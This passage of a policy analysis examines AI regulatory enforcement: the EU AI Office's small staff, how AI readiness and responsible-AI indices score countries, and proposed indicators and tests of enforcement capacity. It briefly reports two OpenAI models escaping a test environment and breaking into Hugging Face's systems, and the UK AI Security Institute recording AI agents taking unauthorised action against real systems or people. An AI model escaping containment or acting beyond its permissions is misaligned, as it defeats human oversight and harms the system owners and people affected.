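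The Office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) repeats a late September figure from the New York Times of about 40 for the AI safety unit. These are probably two counts of the same unit, and neither covers the whole Office. For comparison, Ireland's data protection authority has about 250 employees.

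In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030, more than four times the current number. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary of the letter, predicts that until then the AI Office will mostly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. That is plausible, although a small team can still be effective if it concentrates on the few companies with the most capable models.

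The Office's first known step was to send information requests. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the Commission sent them to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September, asking about safety, security and copyright. The source is a trade news site, not the Commission, so the date and the number are uncertain. If the number is right, the evaluation unit has about one employee for each company. Information requests are only the start of an investigation, and a company can answer in full without changing anything.

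Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post, and he urged the Office to use its powers more actively. But it was unclear whether the Office could intervene, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. More staff might have helped the Office find out sooner, but would not have changed the exemption.

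Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods are too slow for AI. He belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so party rivalry doesn't easily explain his criticism.

The Commission has responded publicly by defending the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the start of enforcement as an important step towards AI that people can trust (*EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect*, 2026). In the autumn she called the Act a strong basis for dealing with AI agents that escape their environments or deceive people. She also said the EU would keep enforcing its rules and asked national AI safety organisations to cooperate more closely. These remarks answer the charge that the EU might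 retreat, but they don't commit the Commission to the 160 staff or to any date for a first decision.

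## Do AI readiness and AI governance indices do better?

AI indices do not do much better so far. They are specific to AI, but they mostly measure how well a country can use AI or what rules and programmes it has. No well-known index focuses on investigations, decisions or penalties.

Using AI, passing rules for it, and enforcing those rules are separate abilities. A tax office may be able to run a chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions, and parliament may have passed a law requiring the office to test the chatbot for errors. But unless somebody can check the test and order the office to switch the chatbot off, compliance depends on the office's goodwill. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts AI indices into those about development and adoption, those about governance and responsibility, and a few that cover both, but it has no category for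 enforcement.

Five indices come up most often:

| Index | Maker | Countries | Main subject |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Oxford Insights, a British consultancy | 195 | How far a government can use AI to benefit the public |
| AI Preparedness Index | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 174 | How prepared an economy is for AI |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | Global Center on AI Governance, South Africa | 135 | Rules and programmes that protect people from AI's harms |
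| AGILE Index 2025 | A group of Chinese research institutions | 40 | AI development and AI governance |
| OECD.AI Index 2026 | OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | OECD members | How far members follow the OECD's recommendation on AI |

### Readiness to use AI

The Oxford index combines 69 indicators into six areas: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Governance, the closest of these to enforcement, covers whether a government has clear principles for AI, applies them to its own work and helps others follow them. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compiled the index, accept that some governments will pass laws while others pursue the same goals through voluntary programmes. That makes sense in an index about the benefits of AI, but it means a country can score well without enforceable AI rules. The United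 States scores 82.5 out of 100 on governance, slightly above Sweden (81.5) and Belgium (80.0), where the AI Act applies.

The overall ranking also gives extra weight to areas that have little to do with enforcement. Norway ranks 10th and Denmark 11th, even though Denmark's average across the six areas is higher (80.0 against 78.3). Norway scores higher than Denmark only on AI infrastructure and on development and diffusion, so at least one of these must count for more than a sixth of the total. With equal weights, Denmark would rank fifth. A government could therefore raise its rank by building data centres, even though this would not help it investigate companies.

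Users should also check which version they have. Oxford Insights published the index in December 2025 with incorrect scores and rankings, and replaced it in January 2026.

The IMF's index averages scores in four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The last area covers how well a country's laws suit digital business and whether its government is strong enough to enforce them. But the IMF measures that strength with general governance data, not with the records of any AI or data regulator.

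### Why these indices can't confirm the WGI

A country's AI readiness score may match its government effectiveness score because the two share data, so a match doesn't necessarily mean the effectiveness score is right. The 2024 edition of the Oxford index used WGI data among its 40 indicators, according to *Data Critique*, a review of that edition. If the WGI's raters all overestimate a country, an index that includes their scores will repeat part of the mistake.

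A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an AI index gives a weight of $w$ to a WGI score and the rest to data that have nothing to do with it. If both parts vary equally across countries, the index and the WGI score will correlate at:

$$r = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}$$

If the WGI score has a weight of 30% in an index, its correlation with the index is 0.39 even if the new data are uncorrelated with the WGI score. In practice, the new data tend to favour rich, well-run countries, which raises the correlation.

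The Oxford index's 2025 edition has new indicators, but its ranking still resembles the WGI's. Across the 21 EU countries used in the GDPR test, its rank correlation with the WGI's government effectiveness measure is 0.63. The index therefore gives a company choosing between EU countries less new information than the company might expect from 69 indicators.

The readiness indices also resemble each other. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared earlier editions of seven indices of AI and digital development and found a correlation of 0.93 between Oxford's and the IMF's. The average across all pairs was about 0.33, partly because the indices measure different things and cover different countries. The Global Index on Responsible AI correlated weakly with the others, and negatively (−0.44) with Stanford's ranking of AI research and industry.

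That independence is an advantage here. The makers of the Global Index on Responsible AI publish their full method, so it is possible to work out how much of it comes from the WGI or from organisations that supply data to the WGI:

| Indicator | Source | Share of the score |
|---|---|---:|
| Rule of law | WGI | 3% |
| Labour rights in practice | World Justice Project | 3% |
| Access to public information | World Justice Project | 2% |
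| Egalitarian democracy | V-Dem | 2% |
| Civil society's power to hold government to account | V-Dem | 2% |

These add up to 12%, which in the simple model would produce a correlation of only about 0.14, too weak to be significant among 135 countries. Close agreement between this index and the WGI would therefore mean more than it does for Oxford's index.

### How the Global Index on Responsible AI counts rules

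*Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in each country looked for laws, policies and government programmes on 17 topics, such as children's rights and safety. These findings make up 60% of the score. Civil society's involvement makes up another 10%, and what the makers call enabling conditions, which include the indicators in the last table, make up 30%. A country loses between 4% and 10% of its score if its government has used AI in ways the makers consider unacceptable, such as mass biometric surveillance.

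On each of the 17 topics, a country can earn up to 22 points. Up to 16 of them are for what the law or policy looks like on paper:

- The type of document earns up to 12 points. A guideline earns 7 and a draft earns 1.
- Broad scope, public consultation, arrangements for carrying out the rules, and coverage of the topic earn up to one point each.

A document of a given type scores only one point more if it is legally binding. A law gains half a point if it names a body to carry it out.

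The other six points are for what the government does. Each programme or institution earns two points, whatever it is, and at most three count. A country that is much better able to enforce its law can therefore get a lower score. For example, if two countries have identical laws that each earn the full 16 points, one that runs three training workshops gets 22 out of 22, while one that sets up an independent inspectorate that investigates companies every week gets 18.

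Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the index "does not directly assess the effectiveness" of the measures it counts. The index also relies on public evidence, so a government that publishes little may get a lower score than its work deserves.

### The gap between rules and action

The index's results on implementation are more useful than its ranking. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that governments had acted to carry out adopted laws or policies on the 17 topics in 55% of cases overall and 45% of cases in developing countries.

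Even 55% is a generous measure of enforcement, because a single workshop counts as action. Of the 104 countries with at least one adopted law or policy, 70 had held training courses or workshops. Only 28 had an independent oversight body among their measures, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. On the other hand, some governments may have acted without publishing anything the researchers could find.

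The gap is also wide for transparency, the topic most countries have covered. About 58% have a law or policy on AI transparency or explainability, but for 60% of these, the researchers found no sign that the government was carrying it out. Only 18% of countries require their governments to disclose the algorithms they use.

Most rules in developing countries are also voluntary. In those countries, 78% of the cases covered by a law or policy involved a non-binding one, compared with 42% in developed countries. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds work on AI, argues in the report's foreword that the reason is a lack of bargaining power rather than legal skill, because these governments depend on technology from companies they would have to regulate. That fits the earlier cases in which large markets such as Nigeria and Brazil got concessions from Meta, although both countries also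 had regulators willing to act.

The index gives EU countries credit for laws they share. Its researchers accepted the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's law on online platforms as binding national rules on 10 of the 17 topics. The AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 cases in which a country gained an enforceable rule since the first edition. But the researchers counted action only if a national government took it, so nothing the EU's AI Office does would improve any country's score. Within the EU, the index is therefore a better measure of which countries a strict law covers than of which will enforce it.

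### AGILE and the OECD

The AGILE Index has 43 indicators covering AI development and the environment, tools and effectiveness of governance. Chowdhury and Das cite the index for a gap of more than 40 percentage points between high- and middle-income countries on putting rules into practice.

Some of the gap could come from what governments publish. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) reports that countries with public data on their AI governance score markedly higher on AGILE. Openness may well improve governance, but it also makes good governance easier for researchers to find. AGILE's use is also limited because it covers only 40 countries, and those left out include many where a company would have the least other information.

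The OECD (2026) released the technical paper for its own index in February. The index has 28 indicators in five policy areas, including research, infrastructure, skills and international cooperation. These indicators are specific to AI, so the index should depend less on general opinions of a government than the readiness indices do. But the OECD warns that the index isn't meant as a ranking and doesn't measure in absolute terms how far a country has implemented its AI recommendation. A member could score well by funding research and training workers even if its regulator had no staff.

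### Why Kyrgyzstan outranks Singapore

Singapore is 7th of 195 countries on the Oxford index, and Kyrgyzstan is 119th. On the Global Index on Responsible AI, Kyrgyzstan is 31st of 135 and Singapore is 40th. The scores below, all out of 100, show where the difference comes from:

| Index and area | Kyrgyzstan | Singapore |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oxford: policy capacity | 16.0 | 85.0 |
| Oxford: governance | 31.0 | 78.3 |
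| Oxford: AI infrastructure | 43.9 | 74.5 |
| Oxford: public sector adoption | 46.9 | 92.5 |
| Responsible AI: laws, policies and programmes (60%) | 54.8 | 36.8 |
| Responsible AI: civil society (10%) | 34.2 | 3.3 |
| Responsible AI: enabling conditions (30%) | 58.4 | 76.1 |

Singapore is far ahead on what a government needs to use AI. But it has relied mostly on voluntary guidance for AI companies, which earns fewer points than laws on the Global Index on Responsible AI. Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code, adopted in July 2025, gives people the right to object to automated decisions and to appeal to a regulator or a court. It also requires risk assessments for AI systems.

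Under the index's weights, Kyrgyzstan scores 10.8 points more than Singapore on laws, policies and programmes and 3.1 more on civil society, but 5.3 less on enabling conditions. It loses another 2.2 points because researchers documented one case of unacceptable AI use by its government, which leaves it 6.4 points ahead overall.

Part of Kyrgyzstan's lead over Singapore has nothing to do with AI. The share of electricity from low-carbon sources counts for 3% of the score, as much as the rule of law. Kyrgyzstan gets most of its electricity from hydropower, while Singapore gets nearly all of its electricity from natural gas. This difference probably accounts for more than two points of Kyrgyzstan's 6.4-point lead. Of the 38 indicators, this one shifts the rankings most when the index's makers leave it out.

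The makers also tested how much the ranks depend on their choice of weights and scales. Kyrgyzstan stayed between 28th and 37th and Singapore between 38th and 51st, so Kyrgyzstan's lead over Singapore is fairly robust. However, that test can't show whether either country will enforce its rules. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 30 September 2025, only two months after Kyrgyzstan adopted its code, which left hardly any time for it to build a record of enforcement.

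A company that sells automated hiring software could learn from the two indices that Kyrgyzstan has given rejected applicants a legal right to object, and that Singapore's government has more of the skills and equipment needed to examine the software. Neither index shows which country is more likely to investigate the company.

### The case for these indices

There are good reasons to publish these indices even if they don't predict enforcement. Iida and colleagues want to give governments practical guidance on a technology that changes quickly. Adams and colleagues argue that responsible AI remains an abstract idea without measurement, and that much of the debate has relied on evidence from Europe and North America. Their network of more than 160 people reviewed sources in local languages and collected over 68,000 pieces of data, which anyone can download. A campaigner in Ghana can use the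 data to see what the government has promised, then ask what it has done about each promise.

These are strong arguments for collecting the data, but weaker ones for ranking countries by a single number. Levy Yeyati warns that governments "invest for the index", for example by publishing impressive strategies or setting up showcase institutions. He is proposing his own index, so he has an interest in finding fault with existing ones, but the scoring rules support his concern. A government could gain six points on a topic by holding three workshops, which would be much cheaper than hiring inspectors.

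### What happened to a health readiness index

The COVID-19 pandemic tested a readiness index in another field. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on preparedness for epidemics. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. The pandemic began a few months later, and both countries reported very high numbers of deaths.

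In early studies, the index appeared to predict outcomes poorly or in the wrong direction. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with better scores reported more COVID-19 cases and deaths. One likely reason is that well-prepared countries test more people and record deaths more completely. Suppose one country has 100 deaths per 100,000 people and records 90% of them, while another has 200 and records 40%. The official figures would be 90 and 80, so the country with half the deaths would appear to have done worse. Rich countries also have older populations, and older people were much more likely to die of the disease.

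Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, corrected for both problems by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and adjusting for age. After these corrections, countries with better scores had lower mortality. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, but the corrections were sensible and critics could have made them too.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a *Lancet* study of 177 countries, also corrected for age and incomplete reporting, but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. The two studies used different outcomes, which may partly explain why their findings conflict. A country could fail to stop infections and still prevent some deaths through good hospital care.

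Tests of an AI index against published fines have the same problem, because some countries publish much more of their enforcement than others. The health studies also show that correcting the outcome measure can reverse a result, so an AI index that fails to predict enforcement in early tests could still be useful.

### A first test on the AI Act

The AI Act allows a small test that depends less on such records, because governments usually announce which authorities they have named. The table adds the AI indices to the earlier comparison between the nine EU countries that had named both kinds of authority by June 2026 and those that had not:

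| Measure | EU countries | Ready country scores higher | Needed for significance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WGI government effectiveness | 21 | 54% | 76% |
| Oxford index, overall rank | 27 | 52% | 74% |
| Oxford index, governance only | 27 | 63% | 74% |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 20 | 64% | 81% |

Like the WGI, the Oxford index as a whole does little better than random guessing. Its governance scores and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which focus on rules, do slightly better, but both results could easily be due to chance. The test also slightly favors the indices, because some countries had named their authorities before the researchers finished collecting data. Population, at about 72%, still does better than any of them.

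Five of the six EU countries that had named neither kind of authority (all but Croatia) are in the top 20 of the Global Index on Responsible AI. They earned many of their points from EU laws that apply in every member state, including the AI Act.

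## What would a measure of AI enforcement capacity have to contain?

A measure of AI enforcement capacity would have to rate individual authorities on the work that AI rules give them, and show whether one missing skill could stop their cases. The Worldwide Governance Indicators record opinions of a whole government, and the AI indices mostly count rules and programmes. A better measure would use facts about each authority, such as how many engineers it employs and how many of its decisions courts uphold. Researchers could start collecting these facts now, but they would need several years to find out whether the facts predict enforcement.

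### The work of an AI regulator

A data protection authority can prove many breaches from documents that show what data a firm holds and whether people agreed to its use. An AI regulator often has to run the system to find out what it does. To check whether a hiring tool marks down women, for example, the regulator needs thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, a way to feed them to the tool, and a rule for how large a gap in scores counts as bias.

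The law often doesn't say what test result counts as a failure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, most of which name a kind of test without defining failure. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites critics who think compliance with the AI Act may be impossible to measure, partly because there are no agreed benchmarks for bias. A firm could therefore accept an authority's test results and still challenge the standard in court, so the authority needs people who can both run a test and defend it.

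Testing the most capable models can also cause harm. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. An authority that tested such models itself would need staff who know how to contain them.

Regulators also need access that only the developer can give. Anyone can question a chatbot, but an outsider can't read its training records or try a version without its safety filters. In 90 of the 136 provisions, organisations may or must assess themselves, so a regulator will often start from the firm's own results. The regulator may not know which rules apply, either. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, while South Korea sets the figure at 10^26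 and adds two other conditions. To apply either threshold, a regulator has to trust the developer's figure or inspect its records.

AI systems change after release, too. A hiring tool may be running on a different model by the time an authority finishes testing it. Japan's guideline for government purchases of generative AI requires a new check after a major model update, but it binds only firms that sell to the government. Regulators could use reports of serious incidents to decide when to test again, but Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU for AI providers to make such reports.

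Finally, outside the United States and China, the developers of the most advanced AI models are usually abroad. Data regulators sometimes have the same problem, as Clearview's unpaid fines show. A company might sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. A strict national regulator would then get better documents but not a safer model. Some argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so firms that sign the code will probably use them worldwide. If so, people in countries with weak regulators would still get some protection from the EU.

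### Who can test and who can enforce

Schwab and colleagues studied 19 countries and the EU, none of which, by their definition, hosts a developer of the most advanced models. They recorded 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, the safety institutes of the UK, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, have no enforcement powers. The institutes the study covers in five other countries have none either. The EU's AI Office is the only body in the sample that can both evaluate a model and act on what it finds.

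Older bodies are more likely to have enforcement powers. About 48% of the 144 bodies can enforce rules, but the share is roughly 58% among the older ones and 13% (four of 31) among those that governments created specifically for AI. One of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill. The people who know how to test a model therefore tend to work in a different organisation from the people who can fine its developer.

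Schwab and colleagues argue that part of this pattern may be deliberate. Most of the rules they found either apply to organisations that use AI or task the state itself with studying the risks, and they describe this as "distinct design" rather than a shortfall. This design makes sense for a country with no leading AI company, which can supervise its own banks and hospitals much more easily than a laboratory in California. But they treat the institutes' lack of powers as the most important gap in the sample.

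Institutes without regulatory powers can also help, because a developer may share more with a body that can't fine it. The UK's institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit. But another body then has to act on the results, so a useful measure would record whether the authority that enforces a rule can obtain an institute's findings and use them as evidence.

The study can't provide the scores because it covers formal powers, not staff or budgets. It also shows that a measure that gave points only for statutes would underrate Japan and the United Arab Emirates. The dataset contains no binding Japanese law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that firms understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence.

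### Indicators for each step

The table lists at least one proposed indicator for each of the eight steps of enforcement, from legal power to correction. It also lists an easy way to cheat on each indicator, because governments and regulators will try to improve any score that matters to them.

| Step | Indicator | Where to find it | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Powers in force to demand tests, restrict a system and fine its provider | Statutes and official gazettes | Pass a strong law and delay the decree that activates it |
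| Authority | Yearly spending on AI enforcement per supervised firm | Audited accounts and business registers | Record conferences and business advice as enforcement |
| Detection | Systems tested each year without a prior complaint | Annual reports and test logs | Run thousands of quick scans on harmless websites |
| Investigation | Technical staff in post, and their pay compared with private employers' | Payroll data and job adverts | Rename lawyers "AI specialists" |
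| Investigation | Computing power and access to models for testing | Contracts and a practical exercise | Sign an access agreement and never use it |
| Decision | Independence from ministers and firms | Rules on appointment and dismissal, and past dismissals | Guarantee independence in law, then cut the budget of an authority that uses it |
| Sanction | Leverage over developers: local sales, assets and a legal representative | Company accounts and trade registers | Accept a representative with no money or authority |
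| Survival in court | Time to a final judgment, and share of decisions upheld | Court records | Bring only easy cases |
| Collection or correction | Share of cases closed with the fine paid or the fault fixed | Case files and new tests of the system | Close cases on the firm's word |

A measure of enforcement capacity needs to include whether an authority's total budget meets a minimum, as well as how much it can spend per firm. For example, an authority with €3 million a year and 100 firms to supervise has €30,000 per firm, while one with €30 million a year and 2,000 firms has €15,000. But if a basic testing team costs €5 million a year, only the second authority can afford one.

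Staff numbers raise a similar problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, employs 30 people even though it works almost entirely on the risks of AI agents. A team of that size in each of the 27 EU countries would require 810 specialists. A national authority may therefore be right to borrow experts from a shared pool, and the indicator should count the days of expert help the authority can call on. In Britain, for example, four digital regulators cooperate through the DRCF, which has a group for sharing AI auditing skills that other regulators can ask to join.

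The measure should include pay because it affects whether an authority can keep the people it hires. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of AI experts in the US federal government, which can't match private salaries. It also warns that regulators who rely on firms for expertise may get biased advice. The measure should count legal expertise too, since an authority with only engineers could find faults in AI systems but lose in court. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), which is about supervised trials of new AI systems, says authorities must combine technical knowledge with expertise in regulation and fundamental rights.

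A country's leverage over foreign AI developers depends partly on the size of its market, which no regulator can change. But its government can require them to appoint a local representative, as South Korea does for certain firms. A measure of this leverage should include whether the representative has money that a court could seize.

Court delay matters more for AI than for most products because firms replace models quickly. If a final judgment takes three years and the firm replaces its model every 18 months, an order to fix the original model may come too late to help anyone. So the measure should also record whether an authority can restrict a system while a case continues, as Italy's did with ChatGPT.

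New authorities have hardly any cases to count. If an authority has won all three of its appeals, the 95% interval for its true success rate still extends down to 29%. Where an existing regulator takes on AI rules, its record under older laws is probably the best substitute. Past cases should also form a separate part of the score. Otherwise, the score might predict enforcement only because authorities that handled many cases before continue to do so, and a government couldn't use it to judge whether hiring engineers would help.

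### Can regulators assess themselves?

The easiest way to collect these facts is to ask the regulators, as the UK has tried to do for several years. In 2022, the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* reported on interviews with staff at British regulators of different sizes, who described gaps in knowledge and skills, poor coordination, tight budgets and difficulty keeping talented people. The institute proposed a shared hub for expertise and training so that each regulator would not have to build everything alone.

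The UK government later asked key regulators to explain publicly how their AI capability compared with their needs. *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* set a deadline of 30 April 2024. According to techUK, a trade association, the responses from the equality and medicines regulators showed a desperate need for resources. It said the government's £10 million fund for regulators' AI skills would support separate projects but not raise their overall funding.

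A regulator's frank account of its own weaknesses may not be accurate, since a regulator that wants a bigger budget has a reason to describe itself as weak. Others may instead want to look ready. In the UK government's *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, ministers ask 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year, which may give those regulators a reason to appear prepared. The plans could still be informative, but counting them would measure how well regulators respond to ministers rather than how well they can enforce AI rules.

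*The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* divides regulation into stages and activities, and regulators can assess themselves at three levels, from a summary to individual activities. A manager could use it to find out, for example, that staff can write guidance on AI but can't audit a model. It is less suitable for ranking countries because each regulator scores itself.

A practical exercise would be harder to game. Medical laboratories already take tests in which an outside body sends them all the same sample and compares their results. Researchers could do the same with AI by building a hiring model that marks down applicants over fifty and giving each authority four weeks to find the fault. Some authorities should get a model with no fault, so that they can't earn full marks by always reporting bias. The exercise would cover only technical skill, and authorities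 might refuse to take part, but it would show what their staff can do, which can't be learned from job titles and strategies.

### What the 2026 evaluation framework adds

To measure powers and independence, evaluators have to read laws and make judgements. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) provides a careful method for this. Evaluators fix a date and list every official document in force or adopted by then. They score each item from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive), citing the provision that justifies the score. At least two people should score the same country separately, and the final record keeps their original scores so that readers can see where they disagreed.

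The method is more useful here than the overall score it produces. It has 25 criteria in five equally weighted categories, including economic growth and public trust. An authority's resources and expertise are one of four items under one of six criteria in one category, so their weight in the total is:

$$\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{4} \approx 0.8\%$$

Moving from the worst mark to the best on this item would raise a country's score by only 0.03 points on the five-point scale. The top mark also depends on what official documents guarantee, such as long-term funding and a recruitment plan, not on whether the money arrived or anyone was hired. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that the framework assesses policy on paper, and they leave comparisons with enforcement records to later studies.

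They also separate missing provisions from missing information. If evaluators can't tell whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. This is fair to countries whose documents are hard to find or translate, but a measure that included budgets and staff would have to avoid rewarding secrecy. Suppose an authority scores 4 on three items and hides a budget that deserves a 1. Its average is 4 if evaluators leave out the budget and 3.25 if they include it. A simple remedy is to publish the range of averages that the lowest and highest possible marks for the missing item would give, in this case 3.25 to 4.25. The authority could narrow the range by publishing its accounts.

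### How the choice of average changes the ranking

Someone then has to decide how to combine the indicators. Suppose two countries are scored from 0 to 100 on five of them. Country A has strong laws and good staff, but developers give it no more access than they give the public. Country B is mediocre on all five.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legal powers | 90 | 60 |
| Technical staff | 80 | 60 |
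| Testing access | 5 | 50 |
| Independence | 85 | 55 |
| Speed of courts | 80 | 60 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **68** | **57** |
| **Geometric mean** | **48** | **57** |
| **Weakest link** | **5** | **50** |

The arithmetic mean adds the five scores and divides by five, so A's strengths make up for its lack of access. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root, so one very low score drags down the result:

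$$(90 \times 80 \times 5 \times 85 \times 80)^{1/5} \approx 48$$

The weakest link is simply the lowest score. A leads on the first measure and B on the other two.

Which ranking is right depends on the case. To punish a company whose chatbot doesn't tell users that it is a machine, an authority needs only to visit the chatbot online and have a good lawyer, so A would probably do better. To prove that a hiring tool discriminates, an authority may need the access that A lacks. A company should therefore look at the indicators that matter for its own product before any total.

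The geometric mean is also sensitive to very low scores and to the choice of scale. If A's access score rose from 5 to 20, its geometric mean would rise to 63, overtaking B's, but evaluators could easily disagree about whether very poor access deserves a 5 or a 20. If the original scores are converted to a scale from 1 to 5, A's geometric mean is 3.36 and B's is 3.28, so A leads although neither country has changed. The geometric mean makes sense only if zero means "none", which is true of engineers and computing power but less clear for independence.

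Ranking countries by their weakest indicator gives the same order on any scale, but it is sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a country's true score is 50 on all five indicators, and each measured score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10. Its lowest measured score would be about 38 on average, so the country would look weaker than it is. Adding more indicators would increase this bias.

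A reasonable compromise is to average the scores for things that can replace one another and take the lowest score across the things that can't. Money can buy staff, computing time or a contract with a private laboratory, so a shortage of one needn't stop a case if the others are plentiful, but money can't replace a missing legal power. Deciding what can replace what still takes judgement, so the measure's makers should publish their formula before they see any results.

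### How to test the measure

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027. Before then, researchers could publish a score for each EU country, with all the data and weights, and save a copy of the WGI scores as they stand on that day. This would prevent anyone from adjusting the scores later to fit the outcome. The researchers would then follow enforcement until, say, the end of 2030.

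The outcome should be as similar as possible across countries. The experiment with undeliverable letters is a good model because every post office got the same task. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine. Researchers could find 20 chatbots in each country that don't do this, pick ten at random, and send the national authority a well-documented complaint about each of the ten. A year later, they would check all 20. If the firms had corrected six of the ten reported chatbots and two of the other ten, the complaints would have raised the correction rate by 40 percentage points.

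The study needs a comparison group of unreported chatbots because some firms would fix the problem anyway. Ten chatbots per group is too few to measure one country precisely, but the 540 across the EU would show whether countries with higher scores tend to do better. Researchers should report the remaining violations at the end, since leaving them alone for a year is bad for users. The study would also need a harder task, such as biased hiring software, because an authority can handle a missing label without any of the skills that difficult AI enforcement requires.

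The measure then has to predict better than what people already have. A simple model is:

$$E = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 Y + u$$

Here $E$ is the enforcement outcome, $C$ is the new score, $G$ is the WGI's government effectiveness score, $Y$ is the logarithm of income per person and $u$ is the error. If $\beta_1$ is clearly positive, the new score adds information. A stricter check is to leave out one country, estimate the model from the other 26 and forecast the missing one. Researchers would repeat this for every country and compare the errors with and without $C$. If including $C$ doesn't make the errors smaller, governments could use the free scores instead of paying to collect the new data.

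The weights in $C$ must be fixed in advance because there are so few countries. If researchers used a regression to set the weights for nine indicators unrelated to enforcement in a sample of 27 countries, the indicators would still appear to explain about 35% of the variation in enforcement, on average.

### Small samples and shared enforcement

Even with fixed weights, 27 countries may not be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation $r$ at the 5% level, after controlling for two other variables, a study needs about this many countries:

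$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 5$$

A study would need 87 countries to reliably detect a correlation of 0.3. With the EU's 27, it could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.54 or more, so a null result from the EU alone would be weak evidence that the measure had failed. Adding countries outside Europe would help, but their laws differ, so researchers would have to compare cases of conduct that is illegal everywhere in the sample.

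Comparing authorities within a country is probably more promising. Ireland's 15 market surveillance authorities, for example, all share one government effectiveness score and one national income, so neither can explain why one authority finishes more cases than another. If better-staffed authorities consistently finished more, that would support the new measure directly. But the authorities supervise different industries, and a medical devices regulator may have harder cases than a consumer agency. Comparing authorities for the same industry in several countries would help separate the effect of staffing from that of case difficulty.

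Shared EU enforcement also makes outcomes harder to attribute to individual countries. If the AI Office makes a company change its model, users in all 27 countries benefit, and researchers might mistakenly credit each national authority with a success. They should leave out the Office's cases and score it separately. Because there is only one AI Office, they can't use a correlation to test its score. They could instead publish forecasts, such as a 70% chance that the Office reaches a decision in a given case within two years, and check how often such forecasts come true.

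Within the EU, the legal powers indicator should record only national differences, such as whether an authority can impose a fine itself or has to ask a court. The AI Act applies in every member state, including France and Germany, which have no binding national rules of their own on general-purpose AI models in the dataset of Schwab and colleagues. Giving every member state the same points for the Act would be correct but wouldn't help to rank them.

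### Measuring willingness

A capable authority may still choose not to impose penalties, as the UK's Information Commissioner has often done with public bodies. Some governments avoid penalties for good reasons. India's AI guidelines propose an incident database that firms can report to without fear of punishment, because officials want them to be open about failures. A measure that lowered a country's score for every missing penalty would count this choice as a weakness.

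Willingness to enforce should be scored separately from capacity. Evidence could include published enforcement policies, ministers' instructions and the share of past breaches that led to a binding order. The two scores should probably be multiplied rather than added, because an authority with no will to act enforces nothing, however many engineers it has. For example, an authority that scored 0.9 for capacity and 0.2 for willingness would have a higher total than one that scored 0.5 for both (1.1 against 1.0), but a lower product (0.18 against 0.25), and it would probably enforce less.

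Researchers can partly separate capacity from willingness by looking only at investigations that an authority has opened. Opening a case shows at least some will to act, so whether the authority finishes it depends more on its staff, its access to the AI system and the courts. But a reluctant authority may open only cases it can close easily, and a minister can still stop an investigation halfway. Giving every authority the same complaints would reduce the first problem. For the second, researchers could count unfinished cases that failed for lack of evidence separately from those that somebody decided to drop.
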